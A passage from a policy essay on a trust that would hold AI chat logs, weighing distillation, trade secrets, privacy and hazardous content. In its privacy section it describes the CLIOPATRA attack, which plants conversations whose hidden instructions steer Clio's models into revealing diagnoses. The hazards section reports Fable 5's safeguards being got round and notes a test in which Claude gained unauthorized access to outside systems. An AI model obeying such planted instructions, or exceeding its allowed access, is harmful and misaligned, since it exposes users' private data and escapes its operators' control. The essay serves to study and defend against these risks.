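In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. The agencies believe that such distillation campaigns make it significantly quicker and cheaper to train a frontier model.

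Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China, so both have reasons to stress the threat. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to China's AI industry. But companies would be unlikely to create thousands of fake accounts unless they valued what they collected.

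The objection has weakened since the start of 2026 because the public interface is becoming harder to exploit. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. A rival would gain more from any other source of transcripts as such defences improve.

Rivals already look for other sources of transcripts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of a news story, mentions developers buying users' transcripts from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that this trade is much harder to prevent. Transcripts published by a trust would be even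 easier to obtain, and the developer would have no suspicious accounts to block.

Logs can also contain information that the product doesn't show. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several developers give users only a summary of it. A complete log would reveal the full reasoning, which distillers want. The US agencies list the extraction of reasoning among the more advanced tactics, and ClawBeat describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges that targeted it.

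A distiller who uses the product has the advantage of choosing the questions, while logs contain only what users happened to ask. So a small release of ordinary chats without the hidden reasoning would probably add little to what a rival can already get, but a large release of agents' traces with the reasoning included could add a great deal.

### Matching the protection to the secret

Trustees could delay a release, publish only a sample, replace the real records with synthetic ones, or make recipients promise not to use the data to compete, but none of these measures works for everything in a log.

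| | Delay | Small sample | Synthetic data | Promise not to compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes and customers | Good for volumes, poor for customers' names | Good for volumes if the sampling rate is secret | Good for counts | Poor, because it is hard to prove that a rival used a figure |
| Hidden instructions | Good once new ones replace them | Poor, because one transcript may be enough | Good if it leaves them out | Fair, because copied text is recognisable |
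| Safety filters | Good once new ones replace them | Fair | Good for counts of blocked requests | Poor against people who want to evade the filters |
| Outputs | Fair, because old outputs still help a rival that is behind | Good without the hidden reasoning | Poor | Fair, but it binds only those who sign |

Sampling is especially useful for outputs, because people who check a model usually need far fewer transcripts than people who want to copy it. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in about 2% of medical conversations. A random sample of 3,000 medical conversations is enough to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point, 19 times out of 20. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February collected more than 5,000 times as many exchanges.

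Rare failures are harder to find this way. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a researcher would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. The trustees would do better to search the full logs themselves and release only the cases they find.

Synthetic data worked for Seattle's trip counts, but synthetic conversations have to be written by a model. If the developer's own model writes them, they are new outputs of that model, and a rival can train on them. A different model might leave out the original model's mistakes, which are what the public most needs to see.

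A promise not to compete binds only those who sign it, so if a researcher leaks the transcripts, a company that never signed can train on them. Holding transcripts back for a year makes them less useful to a leading rival, but it could also delay news that a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The trustees could avoid some of that delay by publishing their findings at once and holding back only the transcripts.

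The safest arrangement is to keep the transcripts on the trustees' computers. Researchers would run their queries and programs there, and take away only results and a few excerpts that the trustees had checked. Trustees could then protect most trade secrets without hiding the model's failures, so this half of the fourth premise holds for closed access but not for open publication of transcripts in bulk.

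### Who decides what to black out

American AI laws let developers make the first decision about what to withhold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish documents about how they manage serious risks, but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets developers redact trade secrets.

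Neither law requires developers to publish their logs. SB 53 also puts the incident reports that developers send to the state outside California's public records law, so a request like Kirk's could not obtain one. Developers must explain each redaction, which is useful, but no independent person has to approve the redactions before the document is published.

A data trust could reverse the order by having the developer deposit everything first and mark what it considered secret. The trustees would then decide whether to accept each claim, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. The EU's Digital Services Act has another good rule, which requires a platform that objects to a researcher's request because of trade secrets to propose another way to provide suitable data. Under such a rule, Waymo would have had to propose an alternative if it refused to say how many cars had stopped.

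### Whether compelled deposit would be a taking

If a law forced developers to put their logs in a trust, they might argue that the government had taken their property. The US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays fair compensation.

The justices in the Seattle case disagreed about this, although neither party had raised it. Justice Gordon McCloud warned that the majority's reading of the records law would let one corporation obtain a competitor's trade secrets "just by asking", with no compensation. The majority replied that the companies had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, because the city had never promised secrecy and had no power to promise it.

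Both relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide case in which the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted its data. The law guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. In 1978 Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after that, because it knew the rules and chose to submit the data in return for permission to sell pesticides.

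By this reasoning, a law that took effect next year would be easier to defend for future logs than for logs developers had already collected under the old rules. But the Court has since limited what the government can demand in return for permission to sell something. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them give up. The Court reasoned that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. Developers would argue that selling access to a chatbot is no more a special benefit than selling raisins, while the government would argue that chatbots are dangerous enough for *Monsanto* to apply.

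A product's danger may not be enough to justify forcing its maker to reveal trade secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand, because the law would have taken their trade secrets without compensation.

If the trustees kept the logs confidential and published only findings, the developer would keep its secrets and would find it hard to show much loss. If they published millions of transcripts, those secrets would be lost. Even then, *Monsanto* suggests that the usual remedy is money, not an order to stop, so the government could go ahead if it was willing to pay.

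The amount would be hard to settle. In the Seattle case, a Lyft witness, asked what the company would pay for Uber's zip code data, could say only that it "would be worth every penny". A developer that claimed billions for its transcripts would have to explain why it sold the same kind of output to the public for a few dollars per million tokens.

### A request from a rival's nonprofit

Suppose a nonprofit asks the trustees for a million of developer A's transcripts to study wrong medical advice, and developer B provides 80% of the nonprofit's budget.

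This is close to what Justice Gordon McCloud feared, but trustees would have more options than a city does. Seattle generally could not refuse Kirk because of who he was or how he planned to use the reports. Trustees could ask who is paying, who will see the data and why the study needs so much of it.

Funding from B should not disqualify the nonprofit. Competitors have a strong incentive to find each other's faults, and a true finding about A's model is useful no matter who paid for it. But the funding is a good reason not to give the nonprofit the transcripts, since a million of them could be valuable training data for B.

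The trustees could start by offering 3,000 randomly chosen medical conversations, which the nonprofit's researchers would read on the trustees' computers. The conversations would not include the hidden reasoning or A's instructions. A could point out trade secrets in the draft report, but only the trustees could remove them, and the report would have to name B as the main funder. A nonprofit that A funded would get the same terms for B's logs.

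The nonprofit might reply that 3,000 conversations are too few, because it is looking for a mistake that happens once in 100,000. That would be a fair objection, and the trustees could run the nonprofit's search program over all million conversations. The search would probably find about ten cases, which the trustees could show to the researchers and to independent doctors. If the nonprofit still insisted on taking away the other 999,990 transcripts, the trustees should refuse.

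## The privacy of people in the logs

The fourth premise also requires trustees to separate personal details from the information the public needs. Trip records and conversations can both identify people, but in different ways, and the usual protections for trip records are much less effective for conversations.

### Four points on a map

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) found that four points of time and place single out 95% of phone users, the result that worried Seattle's researchers. The study used fifteen months of records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location every hour, to the nearest antenna. If you know where a colleague was at four particular times last month, probably only one person's record in the data matches, and it shows you everywhere else the colleague went.

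Making the records coarser protects people only a little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser reduces it by only about a fifth. Including more people in the dataset doesn't hide individuals well either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the risk at 22% or more, while the United Nations' centre for humanitarian data accepts at most 5%.

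Cities can avoid this by publishing totals for whole neighbourhoods, or synthetic trips like Seattle's. However, Pang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) caution in *Synthetic Human Mobility Data Generation* that synthetic data does not automatically guarantee privacy.

### Why removing names is not enough

A conversation often contains enough about a person to start a web search, whereas an attacker who wants to find someone in location data must already know something about them. The tenant who pasted in her landlord's letter, for example, also mentions a son with asthma and a damp flat, and twenty messages later she may ask for help with a speech for her choir's fiftieth anniversary. These details remain after the names and the address are removed. People also paste in CVs, contracts and messages from friends, so the logs contain details of many people who have never used the chatbot.

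Researchers have tested how easily AI can use such clues. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked professionals how they used AI at work, with some identifying details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. One model picked out 24 in which the scientist discussed published work, and another searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Li checked the seven top-rated cases by hand and accepted six. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author and so identified the scientist. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

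Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used an AI agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists, and judged that it got nine right and two wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm these matches, so they also ran a test with known answers, using 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After they removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. It would probably do worse on people who are trying to hide their identity, which these users were not.

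Wen and Li (2026) ran the most thorough test, in *AgentDoxx*. They searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and found 43 matches that held up, or 3.4%. They then had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew who each one described. Human readers could not tell these interviews from real ones. The best models identified almost half of the people. Three models with freely available weights identified between 15% and 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

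Wen and Li also tested the usual defence, which is to mask names and similar identifiers with standard software. They ran the software on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The software had changed only 0.42% of the characters, and it missed the combinations of ordinary facts, such as a job, a project and a period of years, that often identify people. Replacing such facts with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%. But false facts could ruin a log for safety research. For example, whether a chatbot's medical advice was wrong may depend on the patient's age and illness, which this method would change.

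Everyone in the artificial interviews had a public web page about them, so these rates are too high for ordinary chatbot users. But even if only 0.34% of conversations were identifiable, a tenth of the rate for the real interviews, publishing a million conversations could expose about 3,400 people. The risk also grows after publication, because newer models can identify more people from the same text. From the same 143 interviews, before masking, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 identified 42% of people, and one from July 2026 identified 95%.

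### Clio: summaries of large groups

Trustees could instead publish descriptions of what many users do. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, now Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. The tenant's conversation might become "asks whether a tenant may withhold rent until repairs are done".
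2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups. It places a number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
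5. A final model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description seems to reveal private information.

Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad topics. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the method safe, because it relies on models following instructions.

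In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use the tool. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes studies by teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose the questions and saw only grouped results. Anthropic could check their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block findings it disliked.

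This is probably the closest existing example of the closed access that a log trust could offer. But Anthropic chose the teams, ran the tool, and decided which groups to alter or withhold. It altered or withheld less than 5% of them in each study. Trustees could do all of this instead. They could also let a few staff read a sample of conversations to check the results. Nobody did this in the pilot, which Anthropic says made misleading categories hard to catch. Anthropic dropped the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

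Privacy specialists at Imperial College London also audited the results for Anthropic, with two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified no one but did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

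### An attack with planted conversations

The auditors worked only from published results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) considers an attacker who also puts conversations into the system. Suppose Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and the attacker wants to learn the diagnosis of a man they know is 47 and has trouble breathing. The attacker writes 49 conversations about a man of that age with that symptom, and hides instructions in them that tell Clio's models to include medical details. If the man's real conversation lands in the same group, the group reaches 50 and his diagnosis may appear in the published description.

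Annamalai and colleagues tried this on their own copy of Clio, with 100 artificial medical conversations as targets and 1,000 real conversations as background. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack found a diagnosis in the description for 17 of the 100 targets, and all 17 diagnoses were correct. With the open Qwen models, it found a diagnosis for 65 targets, and 98% were correct. In a further round where the attacker knew more symptoms, 163 descriptions revealed a diagnosis, and Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them. The model running the check gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that ages and common illnesses don't identify anyone.

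The attack gets harder as the number of background conversations grows. With 100,000 conversations, it succeeded against 2% of targets on the Claude models, even though the attacker knew five of the target's symptoms. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but wildly impractical, because an attacker would not know a study's questions or dates and most of the planted conversations would never be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know about a study in advance.

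Random sampling seems to be a strong defence. If a study uses one conversation in 4,000, the attacker has to plant about 196,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation still has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being there. But trustees would lose this defence if they searched the full logs for rare failures. They would need people to check each description before release, and even that might not be enough, because in one version of the attack the diagnosis appeared as the topic of an innocent-looking request for help with a paper on COVID-19.

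### Urania: a mathematical limit

Google's Urania uses differential privacy, the method that Seattle's researchers applied to trip counts, so that its protection does not depend on how well a model behaves. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, set out these steps:

1. Urania summarises each conversation and turns the summary into numbers, as Clio does.
2. It finds the centres of the groups with a version of k-means that adds random noise, so that no single conversation has much effect on where a centre lies.
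3. It adds noise to the number of conversations in each group and drops any group whose noisy count is too low.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common.
5. Another model writes a description from those keywords alone.

The tenant's conversation might add one to each of the counts for "housing", "rent" and "repairs". Her name can't appear in the counts, because it isn't on the list. Planted instructions can't make the last model repeat her words either, because that model never receives a conversation.

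Urania's privacy protections make its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's results. That share fell from 72% at the loosest privacy setting to 8% at the strictest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting was fairly loose, since its total privacy budget of about 5 lets one conversation change the probability of a result by a factor of nearly 150.

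In practice the method may protect people better than it guarantees. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania with a budget of 25, which allows a factor of about 72 billion and so guarantees almost no privacy. On the Claude models, the attacker's answers were right only 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes put the wrong disease in the description.

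More data and simpler questions allow much stricter budgets. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and reported statistics such as how often people asked to change a background. The budget for all the statistics together was at most 0.04.

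### What the noise hides

Urania's guarantee, like the one for Seattle's trips, covers single records, but a person with a long illness might have twenty conversations about it. To protect all of them, trustees would have to limit how many conversations each user can contribute and add enough noise to hide a user's entire contribution.

Suppose the limit is 20 and the privacy parameter, epsilon, is 0.5. Removing one user can change a count by as much as 20. The usual choice is Laplace noise, in which values further from zero are less likely. Its scale is the largest possible change divided by epsilon, here 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. The standard deviation is the scale times the square root of 2, or about 57. In 95% of cases the noise moves the count by less than 120 in either direction.

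| True count | Where the published count falls 95% of the time | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,880 to 5,120 | The count to within about 2% |
| 40 | −80 to 160 | Almost nothing |

If the true count were zero, the published figure would still be 40 or more about 18% of the time, so a reader who saw "40" could not tell whether the event had happened.

This is a serious drawback for safety research, which often needs the rare events. Forty conversations in which a model helped someone plan a poisoning matter far more than 5,000 about recipes. Clio has the same weakness because it drops small groups. More data makes rare events easier to count, since something that happens once in 100,000 conversations will happen about 5,000 times in 500 million. But the public would still learn only how often it happened, not what went wrong.

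For rare failures, somebody has to read the conversations. The trustees' staff could do so under a duty of confidence, work out what triggered the mistake, and try to reproduce it with an invented user. If the chatbot also told an invented patient that syphilis stops being infectious once the sore heals, the trustees could publish that exchange without quoting any real patient. This wouldn't work for every failure, because an agent's mistake may depend on the private systems of the company that was using it. The trustees might then have to publish only a general description or ask the company for permission.

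The privacy half of the fourth premise therefore holds for statistics on common uses. It holds for rare failures only if the trustees can read the original transcripts in private and publish something else. It does not hold if transcripts are released in bulk.

### Consent and the trustees' legal duties

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used is the data's controller and carries most of the legal duties. Trustees who decide which studies may use the logs would be controllers, possibly jointly with the developer. They could avoid this only by following the developer's instructions, which would mean giving up their independence.

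As controllers, the trustees would need a legal basis for holding the logs, such as a legitimate interest in research. Conversations about health, religion, politics or sex need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits research with safeguards. The trustees would also have to assess the risks beforehand, secure the data, keep it no longer than necessary, and tell the people in the logs that the trustees have it. Research bodies can post a public notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

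Users' rights to see and erase their data would apply to the trustees too, with some exceptions for research. The trustees can't easily find a user's conversations if they have removed all account details, but keeping those details would make a leak much worse. The developer could replace each account name with a random code and keep the key. When a user asks for erasure, the developer can send the trustees that user's code.

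None of these duties apply to anonymous data, but the test for anonymity is strict and considers both current technology and how it may develop. Anthropic's threat model uses three criteria from draft European guidelines: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. A well-protected total can meet these criteria, but transcripts without names often won't, now that a 50-cent search may identify the speaker. In 2025 the EU's highest court accepted that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Trustees with full conversations and web access would struggle to rely on that ruling.

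Consent is a weak basis for such a large archive. When Li reported that scientists had been identified, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with general workers, the AI had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. For sessions since March 23, 2026, Anthropic tells participants that it may share their responses with outside researchers or journalists, in line with choices they make during the session. These terms are clearer, but they are easier to explain to someone who has signed up for an interview than to someone asking an AI about a rash. A tenant who writes about her landlord also can't consent on the landlord's behalf. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but this is of little use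 once a file is public.

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

Even careful trustees may have to hand over logs if a court orders it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs, partly to see how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under the order ended that September.

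The two sides had meanwhile agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She reasoned that removing those details and limiting who could see the logs by court order would protect users, and that conversations without any news articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

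In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them for the publishers' content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In September the US government backed OpenAI on the separate question of copyright (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). By early November the publishers, who say OpenAI infringed their rights in 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

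American courts could subpoena logs from a trust even if it wasn't being sued, and a promise of secrecy in the trust's terms would not override the subpoena. In 2011, Boston College received subpoenas on behalf of British authorities for interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries. The interviewers had promised to keep the recordings secret until the speakers died, but the college still had to surrender some of them. An appeals court cut the number from 85 to 11.

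Trustees could ask a court to make litigants seek the logs from the developer first, since the developer normally has the same logs. That argument fails if the developer has deleted its copy, as the publishers accuse OpenAI of doing. The trustees would then hold the only evidence. This might help someone a chatbot had harmed, but it would also attract requests from divorce lawyers and the police. A contract could require the developer to keep its originals for five years, but litigants could then request any conversation from that period.

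The trust can best protect people by keeping less data about them. The trustees could delete full conversations after perhaps a year, unless a study or a court case needed them, and keep the statistics. They should leave the key that links account codes to names with the developer, so that nobody could use the trust's copy to look up a named person directly. US health authorities can issue certificates that bar researchers from disclosing identifiable data in court without the person's consent. These might cover a study of medical conversations but probably not a general archive, so wider protection would need new legislation.

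If a subpoena arrived, the trustees could offer to run the search themselves and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected a similar offer from OpenAI, but OpenAI was the defendant. A court might trust the search more if the people running it had nothing to gain from the result.

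## Misuse of released logs

The argument's fifth premise is that releasing what is left, after trustees have removed trade secrets and personal details, does bounded harm. Nobody who handled Seattle's bike data had to worry that a table of trips would help someone build a weapon. AI logs can contain material of that kind, which leads to an argument against releasing them at all:

1. A leaked trip record harms the traveller or the company that supplied it.
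2. A leaked AI log may help someone harm strangers.
3. Nobody can undo publication.
4. Trustees who release AI logs therefore expose strangers to a harm that has no clear limit and that the trustees cannot stop.

Trip records mostly fit this description, but there are exceptions. In January 2018 a student noticed that a public map of routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers were almost the only people using the app in some war zones. Although the map contained only totals, it endangered people who had never used Strava. But an attacker could learn only where to go from the map, whereas they might learn how to do something harmful from an AI log.

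Publication is also permanent in practice. *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants, has unusually careful removal rules. When the maintainers agree to remove a conversation, they leave it out of the next weekly version and erase the older versions. Everyone who downloads the collection promises to delete whatever the maintainers later withdraw. But the hosting site counted 626 downloads in a month, and the maintainers can't check whether every downloader does so. Released conversations are easy to search, too. In July and August 2024, people used an early version of *WildVis* (2024), a search tool for public chat logs, more than 18,000 times.

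However, saying nothing can also cause permanent harm. If a chatbot tells people with syphilis that they are no longer infectious and the trustees don't warn anyone, some of those people will infect others. The trustees can usually warn the public without publishing the log, so the permanence of publication is mainly a reason to release a little at a time, since they can publish more later but can't take back what is already public.

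That leaves the claim that a log may help someone harm strangers, which depends on what the log contains.

### What makes a log hazardous

Some logs contain requests that got past a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published. It identified seven popular jailbreak texts that users had pasted in repeatedly, with success rates from 16% to 71%. Many were exact copies of texts already circulating online, so publishing them gave attackers little new information. A jailbreak that nobody else has seen is more dangerous, because it works until the developer notices it.

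Logs may also contain answers about weapons or breaking into computers. If the safeguards worked, the log shows a dangerous question and a refusal, which doesn't help an attacker. The hazardous logs are the ones in which the safeguards failed, and these are also the logs outsiders most need to see.

Agents' traces can describe unfixed software flaws and may record real break-ins. In July, CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reported that Claude had got into the systems of three outside organisations. A full trace of such a run would show, step by step, how to enter that organisation's systems.

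Finally, some records describe how a developer watches for misuse. An attacker who reads an incident log about why a monitor missed an attack can learn what that monitor fails to detect. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to collect far more information on incidents, but warn that the information could help malicious people and that sharing it needs coordination.

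### How common hazardous logs are

Nobody appears to have published the share of logs that would help an attacker. The available figures count conversations that a filter flagged, and the filters use different criteria.

WildChat and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), another public collection of a million conversations, used general filters for offensive or unsafe text. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* used AI models to sort conversations by type of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a much narrower filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which its developers ran on real traffic. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June and has given a figure for its safeguards, which cover hacking, distillation and most questions about biology and chemistry.

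| Source | What the filter flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Users' messages that either of two filters found toxic | 10.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Users' messages that one filter flagged for something other than sex | About 0.7% |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | Conversations with any unsafe message | 5% |
| *sharetrawl* | Conversations with any kind of harm, mostly misinformation | 6.15% |
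| *sharetrawl* | Conversations about cyberattacks | 0.20% |
| *sharetrawl* | Conversations about the four types of weapon | 0.13% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Traffic about the four types of weapon | 0.05% |
| Anthropic | Sessions that triggered Fable 5's safeguards | Under 5% |

The large figures are a poor measure of danger. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual, and Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards to catch many harmless requests as well. The more specific figures suggest that between 0.05% and 0.3% of ordinary conversations, or 500 to 3,000 in every million, touch on weapons or hacking. Most of these would be useless to an attacker. For example, a nurse who asks about nerve agents may only want to know how to treat a patient.

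This estimate is rough. People choose which conversations to share publicly, so *sharetrawl* is not a fair sample of ordinary use, and every filter misses some cases. The estimate also doesn't cover agents' traces, where the share could be much higher because programmers use agents to look for flaws in their own software.

### How much the material would add

The best evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

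Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better on some measures. For example, 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

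The trial is partly reassuring about logs, because its participants could ask the models follow-up questions and send photographs of their work, which someone reading an old log cannot do. But it may understate the risk, because novices have trouble getting good answers. On one task, the models often gave the participants incorrect genetic sequences. An expert might have noticed and asked again, and a log of that conversation would give a novice the corrected answer.

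Models have also improved since then, especially at hacking. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, is far better than the earlier Opus 4.8 at writing code that exploits software flaws. The company also believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A trace from such a model could contain a working attack that the reader could not have written.

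But a powerful model can produce logs that are no use to anyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic then tested the same tasks on weaker models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had used, which makes its claim easier to check.

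Neither the trial nor the hacking results show whether a log helps the person who reads it. Finding out would take an experiment that gives one group a set of old logs, another the internet, and a third a current model. Until someone runs it, trustees should assume that most hazardous-looking logs add little to what an attacker can already find, but that a few add a great deal.

### What public chat datasets hold back

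Publishers of chat datasets already have to decide what to do with harmful text. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* includes its unsafe conversations because researchers can use them to study safety. WildChat's later release comes in two versions. The open one, *WildChat 4.8M*, leaves out 1,543,476 toxic conversations, almost a third of the total. To get the full version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, researchers have to explain in detail why they need toxic data, and "for research purposes" is not enough. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* approve each request by hand.

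These rules show that a small research team can manage to control access to logs. But WildChat's filters detect offensive language, which is not a reliable sign of danger. A polite, technical conversation about an unfixed flaw in a hospital's software would probably be classed as non-toxic and included in the open version, while a crude sexual story would not. Trustees would need to sort logs by the harm a reader could do with them.

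The labels can also be hazardous, because they save an attacker from having to search a million unsorted conversations for the few dangerous ones. *sharetrawl* comes with a file that gives each conversation's score and kind of harm, so anyone with access can pick out the 326 conversations about weapons in seconds. Trustees should keep such labels apart from the text.

### A procedure for tiered access

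Tiered access gives different groups different levels of detail. For hazardous logs, it could work in five steps:

1. Software scores each record when it arrives, and specialists read those with high scores.
2. The trustees publish counts, such as how many conversations about weapons got past the safeguards in March.
3. Vetted researchers can study the text of the other conversations on the trustees' computers.
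4. The hazardous records stay in a secure room, on machines with no internet connection. A few people with a specific need may read them there, and they take away only notes that the trustees have checked.
5. Once somebody has fixed the problem that made a record dangerous, the trustees move it to a lower tier.

The scoring can take fairly little compute. For *sharetrawl*, a small model reads everything and passes on anything with even a slight sign of harm to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. To check for misses, the maintainers gave the stronger model 2,000 conversations that the small one had rejected, and it flagged one. At that rate, a million rejected conversations would contain about 500 harmful ones, though the true number could be from 100 to 2,800. Most would probably be misinformation, but some could be dangerous, so even the filtered text should go only to vetted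 researchers. Using several filters would help. Zhao and colleagues used two filters that often disagreed, and when they checked messages that only one had flagged, most were toxic.

Filtered text is enough for a lot of research. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 WildChat conversations, chosen after explicit conversations and attempts to defeat safeguards were removed. A study of wrong medical advice could also use filtered text, but a study of misuse would need the unfiltered conversations in the secure room.

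Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose similar tiers for data about pathogens, with five levels based on how much the data would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The same concern applies to logs, because people can use them to train models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that further training has already stripped the safeguards from some freely available models and recovered hazardous information about pathogens. Dangerous answers in released logs could be useful for such training even if no human read them.

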